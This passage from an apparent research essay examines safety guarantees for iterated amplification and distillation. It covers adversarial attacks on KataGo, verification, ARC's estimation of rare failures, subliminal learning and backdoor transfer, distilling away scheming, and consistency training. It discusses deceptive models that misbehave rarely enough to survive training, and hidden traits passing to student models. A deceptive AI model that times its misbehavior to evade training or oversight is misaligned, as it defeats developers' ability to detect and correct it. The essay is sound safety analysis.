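After a million clean steps of training, this comes to 0.1% for a thousand steps of use and 99.9% for a billion. Hubinger concluded that the guarantee is comfortable only if use is much shorter than training, or if developers can tolerate more than one failure.

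A deceptive model might also deliberately misbehave at random, rarely enough to survive training. If training catches every lapse and deployment lasts as long as training, the model's best rate of misbehavior gives it a 25% chance of surviving training and then misbehaving at least once. If deployment lasts a thousand times longer, the best rate for that case gives it a chance of about 99%.

### Go programs that copy their own search

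Go offers a test of adversarial training on a distilled model. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, works much like AlphaGo Zero. Its network learns to mimic the outcome of its own search, so the network corresponds to the fast model and the search to the amplified system.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

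The researchers trained another adversary against the patched version, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. The adversary loses to amateurs at ordinary Go. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

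More search protected KataGo surprisingly little. At 4,096 visits (search steps before each move), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary still won 97% of games against the version without the passing rule. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The search looks ahead but uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it shares the network's blind spot.

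In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. Within months, the original adversary could no longer win a game against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

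Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense again after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer. They also tested two others. One was nine rounds of the full loop, in which each new KataGo trained against the latest adversary and each new adversary against the latest KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original type of network caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defenses.

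| Defense | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
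| Nine rounds of the loop | Last adversary in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of the loop | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of the loop | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating positions blocked the recapture. The mistake is strange because the network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

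The nine-round loop did make KataGo harder to beat. Each version soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained on, and the new adversary won few games at 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training the defended KataGo. The rings differed mainly in their size and in the stones inside them. Human players handle all of them about equally easily, but KataGo didn't reliably apply what it learned about one ring to the next.

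### How far the comparison holds

These losses are benign failures in Christiano's sense, because KataGo misjudges a position and isn't optimizing to lose. The results therefore don't show that malign failures are equally hard to remove. A model that is unsure about a drastic action can also decline to take it, while a Go program has to choose a move every turn.

Still, avoiding the ring attack seems like a requirement that shouldn't make a hard problem much harder, since amateurs learn it quickly and it doesn't conflict with playing well. Go is also an adversarial game, so training for it should expose weaknesses better than training on ordinary questions. If a superhuman program can't reliably learn this one narrow lesson, Christiano's hope that a wide safety margin will make catastrophe easy to avoid needs more support than an informal argument.

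The comparison provides little evidence about the restriction on workers, because KataGo's search has no similar restriction and every evaluation uses the whole board. But it does illustrate a danger for a tree made largely of copies of the current model, since the overseer can share the model's blind spots.

Christiano's adversary would also have advantages that the Go adversaries lacked, including access to the model's internals. In Tseng and colleagues' loop, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones. They suggested relaxed adversarial training as one way to find attacks faster, so their results partly support trying it.

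The Go results are also a warning about using the tree's ratings as a reward. An adversary learned to beat KataGo by playing it repeatedly, and a fast model learns to get high ratings from the tree in much the same way. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), when an AI helps train or check a main system, the main system is more likely to exploit this "helper" if it directly supplies the training signal than if it only checks for something like an inner optimizer. The paper treats iterated amplification as a best case because the scheme might steer the optimization away from potentially adversarial inputs.

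### Proving that no bad input exists

Verification aims for a mathematical proof that a model behaves acceptably on every input. If c(x, y) is 1 when the overseer would call answer y to input x catastrophic, and 0 otherwise, the claim to prove is

c(x, p(x)) = 0 for every x.

There are two obvious obstacles. Proving anything about a large network is very hard, and nobody can write down a formula for c.

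Christiano suggested addressing the second obstacle by using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification. The specification can be slow because nobody needs to run it once the fast model is in use. Verification would then be a way to distill a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one.

The process could repeat at every round. Developers would start with a trusted model of H and verify the first assistant against it. The model of H, working with copies of that assistant, would then be a system made entirely of trusted parts, so it could serve as the specification for the second assistant, and so on. This still relies on amplification to turn good parts into a good whole.

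The first step needs a model of H that people can trust. Christiano suggested limiting the model to a small range of questions, using weaker models, or replacing H with a simple, explicit core of reasoning. Bounded context would help here, because the lookup table for a restricted worker is already a complete model of that worker, and people could check every entry. The difficulty comes later, when the fast model reads whole messages and the proof has to cover 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

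Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the lack of a specification would be a deal-breaker unless other methods could supply one. He accepted that a proof might in theory carry a guarantee from one model to the next, but expected this to be very resource-intensive. Most verification methods require a specification that can be queried quickly and without limit. Here each query means running an amplified system, and the method would have to generalize from a limited number of answers to all possible inputs.

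Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more compute than the model, verification should take only somewhat more compute too. This is plausible if each round adds only one layer. With four subquestions, the specification then takes five calls for every call to the new model, rather than 87,381. Shah was more worried about the number of consultations. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more of them than training does, with the ratio getting worse as the environment gets more complex.

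Christiano doubted that this holds in general. A proof of acceptability might add little overhead if nearly every model has an acceptable version close by and the main task uses almost all of a model's capacity. Shah agreed that his own argument wasn't a clear obstruction. Neither had shown that the favorable case applies to real models.

A proof can cover every input without checking each one by considering a larger, simpler set of possibilities that includes everything real inputs could cause. Suppose a network's danger score is u − v, where u and v are internal values that always equal each other and lie between 0 and 1, so the true score is always 0. A method that tracks only the range of each value allows u = 1 and v = 0 together, so it can only show that the score is at most 1. That proves the network is safe if the alarm threshold is 2, but if the threshold is 0.5, the method raises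 a false alarm.

Christiano saw this as the same idea as relaxed adversarial training. Letting the adversary also use some attacks that no real input could produce makes the full set of attacks easier to search. A model that resists the full set also resists the real attacks. Developers can train a network to leave the wide margin that such a proof needs, but if they allow too many impossible attacks, every useful model will fail.

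Existing proofs are far from covering a model like p. Reluplex, a verification program from 2017 that Christiano cited, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 internal units each. Later tools have handled some much larger image classifiers, but they typically prove only that small changes to one picture won't change its label. A language model has billions of parameters, and the claim about p would have to cover every message anyone could write.

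### Imitation that asks when it is unsure

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved a different kind of guarantee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), for an imitator that can hand a decision back to the demonstrator, the person or system it is copying. In distillation, the demonstrator would be the tree.

The imitator keeps a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it observes more of the demonstrator's choices. At each step it considers every model that is still plausible. For each action a, it uses the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

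p(a) = min over plausible models π of π(a).

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability, q.

For example, one plausible model might predict that the demonstrator answers a message with probability 0.90, refuses with probability 0.10 and reveals the user's password with probability 0. Another might give these actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. The imitator then answers with probability 0.60, refuses with probability 0.05, asks for help with probability 0.35 and never reveals the password on its own. Even if a deceptive model on the list has predicted perfectly until it has an opportunity to cause harm, it can't cause the harmful action by itself as long as another model on the list gives that action zero probability.

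If the true model of the demonstrator is on the list, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. If q is the probability that the imitator asks for help at a given step, then an action's total probability at that step, including when the imitator asks for help, is at most 1 + q times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to prove that any event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout is also unlikely with the imitator. They also prove that requests for help become rare, because the expected sum of q³ over all steps is finite.

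The theorem doesn't require the inputs in use to resemble those in training, a mismatch that usually weakens average-case guarantees. It also covers failures that aren't malign, such as sending money to a stranger. If the tree would almost never do this, the bound applies even if the stranger is very persuasive.

But the assumptions are strong. The imitator's list must contain a correct model of the demonstrator and give it some initial probability w. The imitator drops models whose current probability falls below a threshold α, which must be low enough that the imitator is unlikely to drop the correct one. The chance that it ever does so is at most α/w. If w is one in a million, this bound is below 1% only when α is below 10⁻⁸.

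A realistic model of a tree would start with a far smaller probability. If describing it takes 1,000 bits, w might be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The imitator would have to keep so many alternatives that the limit on requests for help would be useless in practice. It would also need enough computing power to track them all, and ordinary neural network training doesn't maintain such a list. The demonstrator must also be available throughout, so the tree can't be retired as soon as training ends.

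### Estimating rare failures without waiting for one

A million clean tests can't rule out a failure that happens once in a billion inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to estimate the rate of such failures from the network's weights instead. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate, even if they had never seen a catastrophic output.

Understanding how a model's internal units combine might let us estimate its failure rate without finding an input on which it fails. Suppose a model fails only when a trigger phrase activates three units at once, and each unit is active on one input in a thousand. If the units are independent, the failure rate is one in a billion.

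ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 checked numbers have a total score of 40, ordinary sampling estimates an average of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate uses the checked scores only for the numbers they belong to and starts from the assumption that the unchecked scores cancel out, so it gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

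This is a sensible precaution with a model that might be deceptive, since people shouldn't extrapolate from its good behavior on the inputs they have checked. But the estimate depends on its assumption about the rest. In the trigger example, if two of the three units always switch on together, the true failure rate is one in a million, a thousand times the estimate. ARC thinks that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, some structure in the network explains the error, and that someone can point out this structure and correct the estimate.

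By mid-2026 ARC had a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, when its weights are random and its inputs follow a bell curve. The method uses the weights to calculate statistics of the values in the first layer, then uses those statistics to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output. This is more efficient than running the network on samples. ARC conjectures that a similar method exists for every type of network.

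Trained networks are harder because training fills them with structure, and a deceptive goal would be part of that structure. ARC's researcher wrote that they did not yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type," and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag." Finding the structure after training may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each structure as it forms.

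The plan also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive. ARC is willing to learn this from samples because nature, unlike the model, hasn't been optimized to look good to people. That reasoning is weaker when some of the inputs come from attackers, who can send a trigger phrase far more often than it appears in any sample.

Finally, ARC needs a precise definition of a good output, which could be a function far too slow to use in practice. A tree built on a fixed model of H would be a natural candidate. ARC's researcher said they had spent very little time on this recently and considered it the most neglected part of the agenda.

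## What experiments show passing from teacher to student

Researchers have distilled many slow or elaborate systems, called teachers, into single models, called students. In iterated amplification, the tree is the teacher and the fast model is the student. Most experiments measure whether the student's answers are as accurate as the teacher's. Fewer look for traits and abilities that pass, or fail to pass, without appearing in the answers. The restriction on workers is part of how the tree computes, and we have the least evidence on whether a student inherits how its teacher computes.

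### The 2018 experiments

One of the five toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used to test the amplification loop gives the student a permutation σ, a table that shows where a shuffle sends each of 64 items. The question is where item x ends up after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x), for k up to 63. The hand-written algorithm that replaced H split these questions with two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

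σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(x), the algorithm queries σ⁶(x) and gets an item y, queries σ⁶(y) and gets z, then looks up σ(z). Each query contains one item and one number, so the algorithm never needs the whole table. The other four tasks also paired a large collection of facts with a short question, such as what value a variable has at the end of a chain of assignments.

Training began with problems of size 8 and moved to a larger size each time the student matched at least 85% of its training answers. The student was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied. Errors also accumulated with depth, because a harder question needs several correct subanswers. If the student gets 99% of six-shuffle questions right and its errors are independent, it gets both halves of a twelve-shuffle question right about 98% of the time.

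The student still learned all five tasks, using about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning. Christiano and colleagues measured training computation and the accuracy of the student's answers on test questions randomly generated in the same way as the training questions, but they did not test safety.

The experiments also couldn't have shown that isolation survives distillation, because the teacher relied on replies from the student, which had encoded the entire table. σ¹³(x) depends on at most 13 of the 64 entries. An algorithm that carried out every step itself would look up only those entries, but the others might still affect the student's answer.

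### Many steps compressed into one

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied four methods that improve a language model's answers by having it generate extra text, often over several calls. They ran each method on Llama-2-70B-chat, kept only the final results, and trained the same model to produce them directly.

Rephrase and Respond restates a question before answering it. System 2 Attention rewrites the prompt to remove misleading material, then answers the rewritten version. Branch-Solve-Merge judges two replies to a user's request by listing criteria, scoring the replies on each criterion in a separate call, and averaging the scores. Chain of thought writes out the steps of a solution.

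| Method and test | Model answering directly | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with a biased prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with an unbiased prompt | 73.8% | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with people on familiar requests | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
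| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with people on a different benchmark | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| Chain of thought, school math problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

Except in math, every student came within two points of its teacher or beat it. A student could beat its teacher because Yu and colleagues filtered the training data. For the last-letter task, they ran the teacher on each question eight times and kept only majority answers. Without this filter, the student reached 87.5% instead of 98.0%. Some of the gain came from practice on the task, since a student trained on the original model's own direct answers, filtered the same way, reached 69.5%.

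Branch-Solve-Merge is the method most like a small tree. Its student gives a verdict in 4 tokens, while the teacher generates about 2,100. On a different benchmark, swapping the two replies changed the student's verdict 9% of the time and the teacher's 21% of the time. Yu and colleagues had removed every training example on which the teacher's verdict depended on the order. So a student can learn to ignore something, such as reply order, more reliably than its teacher if developers choose the training answers carefully.

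The math result is a bad sign for trees that need many steps in sequence. The student trained on 7,461 questions with answers but no intermediate steps, and it did no better than a model that had never seen the teacher's answers. Llama-2 is an old model, and newer ones may fit more steps into a single pass. But if a fast model can't carry out as many steps in sequence as the tree, it may disagree with the tree even on ordinary questions.

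*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on the results of debates in which five copies of a model each wrote a solution, read the others' solutions and revised their own. The students improved by 4.8% on average but remained slightly less accurate than the debates. The average gain was 4–6% on tests that resembled the training data and 1–3% on others. With a different multi-agent method, AgentVerse, the best gain on school math was only 0.36 percentage points.

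In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that students trained only on final answers could overfit to the task and generalize poorly, so they also trained students on the debaters' reasoning. In one version, a separate model learned to score each step of a solution, and the student trained to write steps that scored well. Another model then judged the written reasoning and gave this student 4.0 for coherence, compared with 1.9 for the original model. Luo and colleagues describe the method as the best on all four of their quality measures, although a simpler method scored higher on two of them in their own results.

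These scores come closer to measuring how the student computes, but they are based only on what it writes. The debaters read one another's work, so the teacher had no isolation to pass on. Luo and colleagues also report better robustness, but they measured it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They scored how closely the student's answers overlapped with reference answers, which doesn't test resistance to deliberate attacks.

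### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses a standard version of their experiment. The researchers give one copy of a language model an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it generate sequences of numbers. They remove anything that visibly refers to cats, then train a second copy, which never receives the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They ask this student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names cats. In these experiments, the student often names cats more than it did before training.

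*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes two later findings about the cause. Much of the effect depends on a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and ignoring these positions during training mostly prevents the transfer. The instruction also affects the teacher much like adding a fixed vector to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector. It is unclear whether the student comes to prefer cats or just becomes more likely to mention them, because most studies used teachers that favored whatever the researchers were testing for.

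Bounded context doesn't protect against this, because the trait is in the teacher's weights or instructions, not in the text a worker handles. A worker could inspect the number sequences two at a time and find nothing wrong.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) can also pass this way. If one round of distillation produces a model that fails on the phrase "seven green ladders", and copies of that model become workers in the next round, their answers might pass on the weakness even if the phrase never appears in the training data.

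Testing students for the teacher's own trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the original trait. If the teacher's favorite color is emerald, the largest change in the student might be toward some other color.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights, and they gave a mathematical reason why a shared start should help. A simplified version goes as follows. Let both models start from weights w, and let the teacher's weights be w + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. For a given training input, let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step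 of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. So copying the teacher on any input, even a sequence of numbers, tends to push the student in the direction that the teacher moved, and the trait can come along. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the change Δ might do something unrelated in its network.

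*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that transfer doesn't require a shared start, although a shared start can make it much stronger. The researchers trained small models to prefer an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. Control students trained on sequences from a model without the preference. The table shows how often students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, in the Pythia family and in pairs that mixed model sizes or families.

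| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out students that picked up little or nothing, so they overstate the typical effect. Even so, the probability rose by 61 points for one student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher. In another model family, OLMo, models that had trained on the same text transferred preferences at least as well as models that shared starting weights.

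The advantage of using the same model was also less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In this setting, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities include the probability of "bear", even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of this training, transfer fell sharply. A tree normally supplies finished answers rather than probabilities, so imitating one is more like training on the number sequences, where sharing a model helped most.

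Tang and colleagues also found that the strength of a teacher's visible preference doesn't determine how much of it the teacher passes on. Teachers that learned the preference from sentences at the start of their training documents passed on much less than teachers that learned it from sentences at the end, although the two groups were about equally biased. Developers therefore can't rule out a large transfer by showing that the trait is weak in the workers.

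### An ability that stays behind

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied abilities that developers want to remove. The researchers trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. A second model trained only on the English text served as the ideal, because it had never learned Korean.

Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, and both came to match the teacher almost perfectly. The researchers next trained both students on some Korean text. The student that had started from the bilingual model quickly regained the language, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The result was the same when the unwanted abilities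 were multiplication and division.

The two students gave nearly identical answers, but one still had most of what it needed to use Korean. Copying the teacher had taught it to stop showing the ability but had not removed it. This is direct evidence that training a model to match another's behavior can leave its internals largely unchanged.

Real developers don't have a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore used standard unlearning methods to suppress the ability in the original model, then distilled that model into a student that started with random weights. The student was much harder to retrain in the ability than its teacher was. In some cases it was nearly as hard to retrain as a model that had never seen the relevant data.

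Training from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it through distillation. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α)w + αβN,

where w is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, and β sets the strength of the noise. Setting α to 0 keeps the model as it is, while setting both α and β to 1 starts over. A larger α generally made the ability harder to recover but required more training to repair the model. The strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

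The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a larger pretrained model, where the goal was to remove knowledge relevant to weapons. That knowledge became harder to recover, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, equal to 0.015% of its original training text.

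### Where the fast model should start

Lee and colleagues' results suggest a problem with starting the fast model from a pretrained network, as developers usually do. If the network has learned from human writing to give in to a certain kind of persuasive essay, training on the tree's answers may only suppress that tendency, and later training could bring it back. The experiments recovered abilities through further training, so they don't show how easily an unusual input could recover them.

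Subliminal learning adds a second problem if the workers are copies of the same pretrained network, because any hidden trait they share can then pass most easily into the fast model. In principle a good trait could pass this way too, such as a disposition to accept correction that ordinary answers don't reveal. But Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colors, and corrigibility may not transfer the way those preferences do.

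Starting from random weights reduces both problems but gives up most of the benefit of pretraining. The student would have to learn language and general knowledge from scratch, and if it learned only from a tree of two-word workers, it would learn only what they can express. It would also still read the whole input at once, and although it would start without the reactions that pretraining leaves behind, it could develop new ones while learning from the tree.

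### Distilling to leave misalignment behind

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed using distillation to remove misalignment. Developers with a powerful model that may be scheming (secretly working against them) would train a weaker model that they trust to imitate the powerful model's work, in the hope that it learns the abilities without the scheming.

The main reason for hope is that developers choose the examples the student trains on. The powerful model may have needed training on tasks where it often cheated, and this may have taught it to scheme. But once it is capable, it can produce any number of new examples on tasks where it doesn't cheat, and developers can filter out the remaining cheating. Filtering is harder during the original training, because that training rewards the model for getting past the filter. Distillation also takes little enough compute that developers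 can try it repeatedly, if they can tell whether it is working.

Greenblatt also suggests questioning the student during distillation. If some examples contain sabotage too subtle for people or the original weak model to notice, the student must understand it well enough to imitate it by the end. There may be a period when the student understands the bad examples but hasn't yet become dishonest, and developers could ask about them then. The student might still answer by predicting what a person would say, so questioning it before it becomes dishonest removes only one obstacle to learning what it knows.

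He rates distillation techniques as only "mildly to moderately promising". Some harmful examples may escape the filter. Even harmless examples might reveal enough about the powerful model that training on them rebuilds a similar internal structure, with similar safety problems. Training a capable model might also tend to produce a schemer whatever the examples contain. He thinks this last case "might be basically hopeless to handle".

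Subliminal learning makes the second worry more serious. One of Greenblatt's central cases is distilling the new abilities a model learned through reinforcement learning back into the pretrained model it started from. This is cheap, but the teacher and student then share the same starting weights. Training an unrelated model instead would probably be safer in this respect but more expensive.

The proposal also raises a problem for iterated amplification, which needs good traits to survive distillation. If a student can learn a schemer's abilities without its scheming, a student of the tree might learn the tree's abilities without its corrigibility. To prevent this, developers would need training examples in which corrigibility visibly changes the answer.

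### Answers from separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) examines whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. It compares ordinary chain of thought with a method that splits a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context.

Researchers measured faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the final answer changed. If an answer stays the same after its stated reasons change, it probably didn't depend on them. They also added misleading cues to the prompt and measured how much accuracy fell. Separate contexts made the reasoning considerably more faithful than chain of thought, but less accurate overall.

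This gain in faithfulness came from keeping the contexts apart while the model worked, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't distill the system. The faithfulness measures involve cutting short or corrupting written reasoning, so researchers can't apply them to a student that answers immediately. Researchers can apply the measures to a student that writes all the subquestions and answers in one context, but each answer can then depend on everything before it. High accuracy alone wouldn't show that the student had kept this gain.

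System 2 Attention offers some evidence about isolation after distillation, because one of its calls never sees the original prompt. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), the first call reads a prompt x and writes a version x′ without the parts likely to distort the answer, and the second call receives only x′. This isolation is weaker than the restriction on workers, since the first call reads everything and could be misled.

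Yu and colleagues distilled this method using trivia prompts that often contained a biased opinion. The original model was 22 points less accurate on biased prompts than on unbiased ones. The student also read the biased opinions directly, but it was slightly more accurate on biased prompts than on unbiased ones. So at least some of the benefit of isolation can survive distillation as a change in the model's behavior.

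That is encouraging, but the test used the same kind of bias as the training. The student may have learned to ignore that kind of opinion but not misleading text in general. The comparison with unbiased prompts is also rough, because the unbiased set contained only 50 questions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a fully isolated tree with its student on text that the tree never opened. Such a test is possible because the tree keeps a log. Researchers could give the tree a long document x and a question, then find a passage that no worker opened. They would replace this passage with something persuasive but irrelevant to make a second document, x′. If the tree repeats the same random choices, it must give the same answer to both, because nothing its workers read has changed. The student p reads the new passage and may change its answer. Over many pairs of documents,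 its interference rate is

I = P(p(x) ≠ p(x′)).

This rate is zero by construction for the tree, but researchers would need to measure it for the student, separately on kinds of misleading passage that appeared in training and on new kinds. They could then let an adversary search for passages that work on this particular student.

The comparison should include another student, whose teacher reads everything but is as accurate as the bounded-context teacher on ordinary documents. The training documents need to contain passages that sometimes mislead this teacher. Otherwise the two teachers might give the same answers throughout training, and students with the same starting weights would learn the same thing from both. Researchers should also train each student once from pretrained weights and once from random weights, to see how much of the interference comes from pretraining.

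If the isolated tree's student ignores new kinds of passage as well as familiar ones, it has learned something general about which text to disregard. If it ignores only the familiar kinds, the benefit of isolation is limited to the kinds of passage in the training examples. A short period of further training on misleading documents, similar to the retraining Lee and colleagues used to restore Korean ability, would then show whether the student had lost its old reaction or was only suppressing it.

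If the answer stays the same in all 10,000 random pairs, researchers can rule out with 95% confidence only interference rates above about 0.03%. The adversary's search is therefore the more important part of the test.

Researchers could run an inexpensive pilot on the 2018 permutation task by swapping two table entries that the calculation of σ¹³(x) never uses and checking whether the student's answer changes. But a student that is right 99% of the time on both versions can change its answer on at most 2% of the pairs. A more informative test would need questions on which irrelevant text is known to mislead models that read it, as the biased opinions did in the trivia prompts.

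## Training or building input restrictions into the fast model

If irrelevant text changes a fast model's answers too often, developers could try training the model to ignore such text, or changing the network so that the text can't affect the answer.

### What a model that reads everything could keep

Let q be a worker's subquestion together with the piece of input it sees, and let c be the rest of the input. Replacing c with some other text c′ can't change the worker's answer. The fast model p reads both q and c, but it could still meet the same condition:

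p(answer | q, c) = p(answer | q, c′) for every q, c and c′.

A model that met this condition exactly would answer q as if it had never read c, and nobody could use c to manipulate that answer. So although the restriction on workers is a process property, this part of it has a behavioral equivalent. The difficulty is the phrase "for every", because training can only use examples. Developers would add a penalty to the usual imitation objective:

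λ · E[D(p(answer | q, c), p(answer | q, c′))].

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers a of

p(a | q, c) · log(p(a | q, c) / p(a | q, c′)).

Suppose p assigns the answer "2019" a probability of 90% with c and 80% with c′, and assigns the remaining probability to "2018". The most likely answer is the same in both cases, but the divergence is about 0.037, so training would still reduce the difference.

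*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general formula of this kind and points out that developers have to choose which changes to make to the input, what has to stay the same, and how to measure disagreement.

A model could minimize the penalty by giving the same answer to everything, so it must also learn correct answers. The tree can supply these with little compute per example. If no worker opened c, according to the tree's log, then the tree's answer is an equally good target for every version of c. One run of 87,381 calls could label a thousand versions of the same document.

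The condition covers only one subquestion at a time. When a user asks about the whole document, c is only the text that no worker opened. Any text that a worker opened may still influence the answer, and p reads all of it together.

### Four changed answers in a thousand

In an invented example, a fast model reads whole application files and answers questions such as when the applicant's last job ended. For that question, the tree's worker would receive only the lines with the dates. Testers make 1,000 pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name, and the fast model's answer changes in 4 of them, or 0.4%.

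If the pairs are a fair sample of real files and names, the true rate is probably between 0.1% and 1%, which rules out a model whose dates often depend on names. But some of the four changes may have nothing to do with names, because p can give different answers to the same file if its output is partly random. Testers should therefore also run each unchanged file twice. If the answer changes in 3 of those 1,000 repeats, the names may have had no effect.

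The rate also doesn't show whom the errors affect. If half of the new names are women's and all four changes involve women's names, the pattern may be real, but it would also occur by chance one time in 16. Swapping the name may also leave other clues to the same facts in the file, such as a school or an address. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that such information can be spread across a text, with no single passage that developers could remove.

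An applicant who wants to change the answer is a greater problem. If each spelling of a name had an independent 0.4% chance of working, someone who could test 1,000 spellings would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that works. The applicant could also add a paragraph to the cover letter, a change the name test doesn't cover.

### Irrelevant text and current models

Averages can hide this kind of instability. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times with the words and 20 times without, then subtracted the differences that random variation alone would produce.

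GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of up to 4.9 points. Mistral Large 3 lost only 3 points overall on a set of difficult science questions, but it lost 53 points on the 10% of questions that the words affected most.

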